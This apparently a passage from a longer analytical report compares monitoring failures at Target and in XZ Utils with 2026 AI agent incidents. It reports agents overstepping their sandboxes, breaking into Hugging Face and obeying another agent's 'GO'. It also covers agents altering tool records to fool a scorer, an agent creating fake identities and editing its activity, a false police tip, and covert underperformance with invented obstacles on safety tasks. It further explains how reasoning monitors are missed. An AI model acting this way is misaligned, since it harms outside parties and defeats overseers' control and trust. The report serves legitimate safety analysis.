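In November and December 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, and other personal information on up to 70 million customers. The main official analysis is the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff relied on press reports and experts' analyses because Target had not yet finished its technical investigation.

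Target had given a small refrigeration contractor remote access to its network for billing, contracts and project management. Attackers entered the network with the contractor's stolen login details. They later reached the shop tills, but the public reports did not make clear how. The contractor's access was legitimate, but the attackers broke the rules by using it and by installing malicious software, so this was not mainly a case of harm through permitted channels. It is relevant here because of what happened when the controls detected the attack.

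| Date in 2013 | Attackers | Target's software and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | enter the network | |
| around 28 November | are testing malicious software on a few tills | antivirus software detects suspicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | have infected most tills and install software to send data out | a second security system, FireEye, raises urgent alerts |
| 2 and 3 December | update that software and start removing data | FireEye raises more alerts |
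| 12 December | | the US Justice Department informs Target of the breach |
| 15 December | lose their access | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

FireEye raised its first urgent alerts about two days before card data started to leave the network, and it identified the outside servers that were to receive the data. According to press reports that the committee cites, the security team did not react. The team had also not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically.

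The committee could not establish why nobody acted on the alert. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", did not indicate that card data was at risk. The committee thought staff might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. That would fit the alarm volumes that security teams report elsewhere, but the committee had no count of Target's alarms.

In September 2013, an outside assessor certified that Target's payment systems met the card industry's security standard. John Mulligan, the company's finance chief, told the Senate that Target had firewalls, detection software and other layers of protection, and he attributed the breach to a criminal attack on its systems (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Testimony*). Neither the certificate nor the list of defences showed whether anyone would respond to an alert.

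The committee suggested several measures that might have stopped the attack, including a second login step for contractors, better separation between parts of the network, and automatic deletion of suspected malware. Automatic deletion would have removed the need for someone to react, but a false alarm could have disabled legitimate software during the busiest shopping season. In a 2017 settlement with 47 US states and the District of Columbia, Target agreed to separate card data from the rest of its network, tighten access and appoint an executive to oversee security.

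### XZ Utils and the trusted contributor

XZ Utils is part of many versions of the Linux operating system. Volunteers develop it in public, and for years it depended mainly on one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who decided which changes to accept and published new versions. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent more than two years as a diligent and effective contributor. Tan eventually received permission to change the code directly and became a maintainer.

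Other accounts meanwhile pressed Collin to share control, complaining about slow progress and arguing that he had lost interest. *XZ Backdoor*, an online overview, dates this pressure to April to June 2022. On 8 June Collin replied that health problems limited how much he could do, and he spoke well of Tan's contributions. According to *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, one of these accounts was never seen again, and another appeared only in discussions of XZ. This suggests that the accounts belonged to the same campaign, but it does not prove who ran them. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent created fake accounts for a similar campaign to pressure a maintainer.

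Asking for help with a project, contributing good code and complaining about delays are all normal in volunteer software development. Collin had the authority to appoint a second maintainer, and it was reasonable to share the work because he had too much of it. Up to that point, everything visible had happened through permitted channels. Adding a backdoor to the program clearly betrayed the project, but by then Tan had the permissions to do it.

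In February and March 2024, Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. The backdoor could have given the attacker access to some widely used Linux systems through the program that handles remote logins. Linux distributors, which package such programs for users, had started to include the new versions in test releases.

### What the signature guaranteed

The digital signatures on the XZ releases worked as intended. They showed that someone with a key the project trusted had signed the files and that nobody had changed them since. On the day the backdoor became public, Liguori (2024) pointed out on a security mailing list that the attacker evidently had access to a signing key, and advised against trusting even older files from the project's website.

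Tan was an official maintainer who signed releases as part of the job, so the signature check correctly identified a trusted maintainer. The project had been wrong to trust Tan. A stolen key would have been a failure of the signature system itself, because the named signer would not have approved the file.

The signature also did not guarantee that the release matched the public source code. Part of the backdoor was only in the release files, so reviewers of the public repository would not have seen that part. Someone could have found the difference by comparing the two, but release files often contain automatically generated material that the repository lacks, so a difference would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

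### How an engineer found the backdoor

Andres Freund, a software engineer who was not part of the XZ project, noticed that remote logins on a test version of the Debian operating system were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He described these "odd symptoms", which he had observed over several weeks, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his message to the security mailing list on 29 March. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but he traced the problem to the original XZ releases.

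The memory errors had been a warning, and Tan responded to them. In a passage that Delalande (2024) quoted in a reply, Freund wrote that the attacker adjusted the malicious code and discussed the supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists. Freund considered this evidence against the idea that someone had merely hacked Tan's computer.

The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent and credits it with averting a large-scale security catastrophe. Freund was lucky that the backdoor slowed down something he was paying attention to, but he also had the skill to investigate and access to the code. Many people could have dismissed a slightly slow login, especially in a test version.

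Users went back to earlier versions, and Collin removed the backdoor in a new release in May 2024. Two foundations that support open-source software warned other projects to watch for similar attempts. Openwall (2024), which runs the security mailing list, reproduced their alert about a "Failed Credible Takeover Attempt" at another project. Such warnings can make maintainers more careful about whom they appoint, but a small project still needs new volunteers and has little to judge them by except their work.

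### What the cases have in common

All three organisations had a control or routine test that detected something wrong. At Target, nobody acted on the warning. At Société Générale and in the XZ project, people did react, but the person responsible for the problem explained it and appeared to fix it. Kerviel cancelled suspicious trades, and Tan released supposed fixes for the errors. In both cases the symptom went away, or seemed about to, so further investigation looked unnecessary.

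Each deception was discovered through a source that the deceivers did not control. Société Générale had a copy of its records from before Kerviel changed them, and then called the bank he had named. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department. Freund examined the XZ program himself instead of relying on its maintainer's account.

For the office agent, this suggests a rule that nobody may close an alert based only on the agent's explanation. If the agent says a strange payment request was a typing error and withdraws it, someone should still compare the original request with the supplier's records. The monitor can save a copy of that request and keep the alert open until a second person signs it off, but it cannot control how carefully that person checks.

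The cases also differ in how much a better architecture could have helped. Limits on gross positions would have directly addressed Société Générale's misleading total, and stronger separation between Target's systems could have kept a contractor's login away from the tills. Narrower permissions would have helped the XZ project less, because a maintainer must be able to change and publish the program. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release might have helped, but Tan gained influence because the project was short of maintainers.

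### The limits of case reports

Hindsight makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts by searching for anomalies in Kerviel's trades when they already knew he was responsible. Those alerts were divided among a dozen teams over about 19 months, averaging fewer than one a week in total. The inspectors' report gives no comparable count for other traders. If honest traders set off alerts just as often, the number alone would have given staff little reason to suspect Kerviel. The size of some discrepancies is stronger evidence that staff should have investigated.

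The bank later searched for similar frauds by looking for people whose trades or behaviour resembled Kerviel's. The inspectors found 315 employees whose profiles required closer examination, but none had used his methods. A warning sign that fits one fraudster can therefore also fit hundreds of honest people. The search did not test the bank's everyday alerts, though, and because it was based on Kerviel's methods, it could have missed other kinds of fraud.

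Case reports are also a biased sample of events. The most successful deceptions may never be discovered, and attempts that controls stop early rarely get a long public report. Suppose a control stops 99 of 100 attacks and the one that succeeds becomes famous. Someone who studies only that case would see the control fail every time. None of the three records includes how often the same controls had worked, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

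People who write such reports may have interests of their own or incomplete information. Société Générale's inspectors worked for the bank that had lost the money, and the criminal investigation limited whom they could interview. PwC relied on their findings and did not investigate the fraud independently. Kerviel accused the bank of negligence, as the Mail & Guardian reported in 2008. French courts later sentenced him to prison and ordered him to pay the bank €1 million, according to items listed with Accountant.nl's *Intern rapport SocGen*. The Senate committee's account of Target depends partly on unnamed sources in the press. The XZ emails and code are public, but they do not reveal who Tan was.

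A single case rarely shows which failure mattered most. Société Générale's inspectors gave five reasons why Kerviel's managers missed the fraud, including weak supervision, tolerance of unauthorised bets and rapid growth. All five were present at once, so nobody can tell from this case whether correcting one would have been enough to catch it.

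## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

Société Générale's inspectors had to work out Kerviel's intentions from emails, trading records and interviews. An AI developer can also store a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Investigators used these records to reconstruct several incidents in 2026. Most of the incidents happened during tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

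### Notes in a shared package service

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began sending each other messages. Hundreds of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, where it could run programs and install software from an internal package service. The sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet, although OpenAI allowed limited browsing for some tasks. Most agents had no tool for contacting other agents. The package service had internet access to download packages, and many agents logged in to it with the same credentials.

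On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the package service asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents did this with the credentials it had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability.

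The notes went through a permitted channel. The service received a valid login and stored the file, as its settings allowed. OpenAI had put the agents in different sandboxes and left out the collaboration tool, but nothing kept them separate inside the service they shared. Lampson would have called this a storage channel, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned about shared components like this one in their principle of least common mechanism.

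Stricter permissions might not have stopped the agents from communicating. After OpenAI removed the shared credentials in early July, agents built a new message board in the same service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this. METR understood that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI could have prevented this by giving each agent its own copy of the service, but it would have had to run and maintain thousands of copies.

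### From messages to a break-in

The later stages of the incident did involve software flaws. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym used a different flaw to gain administrator control of the service. OpenAI fixed that flaw, but agents found others. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

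These stages were failures of enforcement, and engineers can fix each flaw once they know about it. Fixing the flaws would not have stopped the notes, which made the flaws more dangerous. An agent that found a way out of its sandbox could tell hundreds of others on the message board instead of having to exploit it alone, and agents could continue work that others had started.

### Four signals in two months

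OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed the agents' activity several times before the company stopped the tests.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
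| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity put the package service out of action, and responders found that it had been taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the service's access rights | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to Hugging Face's break-in the next day |

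The responders on 27 June had identified the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the outage still did not know about it or did not grasp what it meant. They treated the problem as a compromised service, which it was, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

Société Générale's control teams had made a similar mistake by clearing up individual discrepancies without asking what had caused them. The break-in at Hugging Face also came to light from outside OpenAI, when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

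OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June and investigating the message board might well have prevented the break-in two weeks later. But as in the Kerviel case, nobody outside the company can tell how much this alert stood out, because the published timeline omits the other alerts that staff handled.

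### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and the main message board. From 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

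Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software, but some of the weaknesses may not be exploitable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

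METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

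The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. They reasoned that the group's research would be useful and that they should help their peers.

Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation, although nobody with authority over those systems had approved the action. Companies that let agents approve each other's requests would face the same risk, unless the monitor checks who issued each approval.

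### Altered records

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found clear evidence that agents had altered the record of what their tools did. These alterations were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. In every case METR examined, the agents' stated purpose was to mislead the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out that it had missed larger alterations.

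OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records or different periods. Either way, a hash chain would not have helped with these alterations, because the record was already false when it entered the log. An audit log is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot control the component that writes it.

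METR's report is the best independent evidence about the incident, but its independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed with METR on the seven questions the report would answer, and could remove non-public information from it. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

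The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, so the account of who noticed what and when comes only from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's changes to containment

OpenAI removed the package service from the research sandboxes. Technical controls now prevent high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, although some can use saved web content when their work requires it. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster of computers. The second set should contain an agent that gets past the first.

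OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought. This monitoring had covered most of its internal coding agents but not the tests in this incident. It is now required for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The comparison favours the current monitors, because the company had improved them with this incident in mind.

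Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule directly addresses the decision that went wrong on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run rather than a reason to let it continue. Staff could still start ignoring severe alerts if most of them are false, and OpenAI's reports do not give a false-alarm rate. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

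OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It plans to have its models test its defences continuously. Red-teaming still finds gaps in AI containment and control, which is a good reason to test often and use several layers of defence, but it cannot prove an upper limit on what an agent could do.

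### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

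Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, a tactic similar to the one used on the maintainer of XZ Utils. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

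AISI's sandbox permitted all of this. Its policy allowed internet access, and proposing changes and commenting on them are ordinary uses of GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The agent broke GitHub's rules, but the sandbox did not enforce them. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions.

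The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI's team found the malicious submission and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so it could respond quickly only once the agent produced unusual network traffic. If the agent had sent its messages to the maintainer in a more ordinary way, the monitor might not have flagged anything.

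AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and an error in some prompts made it seem impossible to the agent to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also went beyond its task in some runs where it had everything it needed. In response, AISI is introducing finer control of internet access, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

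### Replaying the incident

The agent had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, their study for AISI. They took the summary of Mythos 5's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from there, with a simulator in place of the real internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

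After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A clear prohibition therefore made a large difference. If AISI had included one in the original instructions, the incident might not have happened. But 3 in 25 is far too high a failure rate for a control used on its own, and with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. An instruction also works only if the model follows it, so it is not an architectural constraint.

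The gap between an agent's answers and its actions is also a problem for anyone who plans to ask it whether its next step is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, and when it was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

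Mythos 5 often justified the attack with bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The models explicitly reasoned about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

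This weakens the case for relying heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning, as OpenAI now does. Such a monitor can catch an agent that writes that its plan is probably unauthorised, but it may miss one that has convinced itself the plan is harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident in which, by Anthropic's account, its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. A check on the action itself, such as a rule against creating accounts on outside websites, would not depend on the agent's reasoning.

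The newest models were harder to study because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is little evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

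Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that this affected real people and organisations. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI exchanged findings during their investigations, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. It is still some evidence, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down its own model's behaviour.

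### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases from its own tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four categories. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw. In two others, it worked around restrictions on what it could reach. In the fourth, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

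In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The model didn't need to exploit a flaw, because a form like this has to accept information from strangers and could not have refused the tip for lack of permission. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the case, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

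A rule that lets agents read websites but not submit anything to them would have blocked the tip, if the monitor recognised every way of submitting data. It would also prevent useful work, such as booking a meeting room or filing an expense claim online. Anthropic chose a broader restriction and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The delay is harder to fix with permissions. Sending a form is routine and would not trigger an alarm for unusual network traffic, and the tip was harmful only because it was false. To notice that, someone had to read the tip and know that the agent had no information about any murder. By contrast, AISI's monitor caught Mythos 5 within about three days because the agent's connection looked suspicious, regardless of what its messages contained.

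### Poor work as a channel

An agent can also cause harm by doing its job badly. On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

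The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two versions, which suggests that the safety tasks were not simply harder. The drop in Astra's performance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and the gap had grown during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The researchers would then at least have known that they needed another way to get the work done.

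OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Astra stayed within its permission to write code, and no access matrix can distinguish a sincere attempt from a half-hearted one. Removing the permission would end the work. Lampson's note on confinement left out this problem of poor performance.

Covert underperformance is also hard to recognize in a single run, because honest attempts fail too. Detecting it, like checking noninterference, requires comparing runs that differ in one respect, but for underperformance the difference shows up only in averages over many runs.

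Detecting a difference in how an agent handles two versions of a task can take many comparisons. Suppose the agent's true completion rate is 16% in one version and 10% in the other, and each item is independent. A researcher would need about 490 items of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. With 100 of each, the difference could easily be attributed to chance. OpenAI could run such a test because it could repeat tasks under different descriptions. A company whose office agent writes slightly weaker reminders to one supplier would rarely have enough similar invoices to notice, and would first have to suspect that the supplier's name mattered.

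Checking the work directly is more promising when the task has a clear standard. If the agent must match payments to invoices, software can count the errors. Research, advice and negotiation often lack such a standard, so the company has to rely on someone skilled enough at the work to recognise a poor attempt.

### Rates, and behaviour with safeguards on

These incidents don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but that figure comes from one model on one very difficult exercise, with open internet access and, in some runs, faulty prompts. The runs were also not independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, and that later agents used accounts and other material it had left behind. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had also influenced each other, so their actions should not be counted as 700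 independent decisions.

Even a large search of records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January, which the company did not identify until August.

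Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because the search included a huge number of runs in which the agent had no internet access or no reason to attack anything. Calculating a useful rate would require counting only the runs in which the agent had both the opportunity and a similar incentive, and estimating how many cases the search missed.

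The incidents are also weak evidence of how agents behave with their normal safeguards on. AISI and OpenAI had switched off protections to measure what the models could do, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the incident.

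These results suggest that ordinary safeguards help a great deal, but they come from the company's own early experiments on a kind of failure it already knew about. The experiments do not show how well the safeguards would work against a different failure, such as a false statement in an ordinary message. Even if safeguards cut the failure rate a hundredfold, from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a service with ten million runs a day would still have 100 failures a day.
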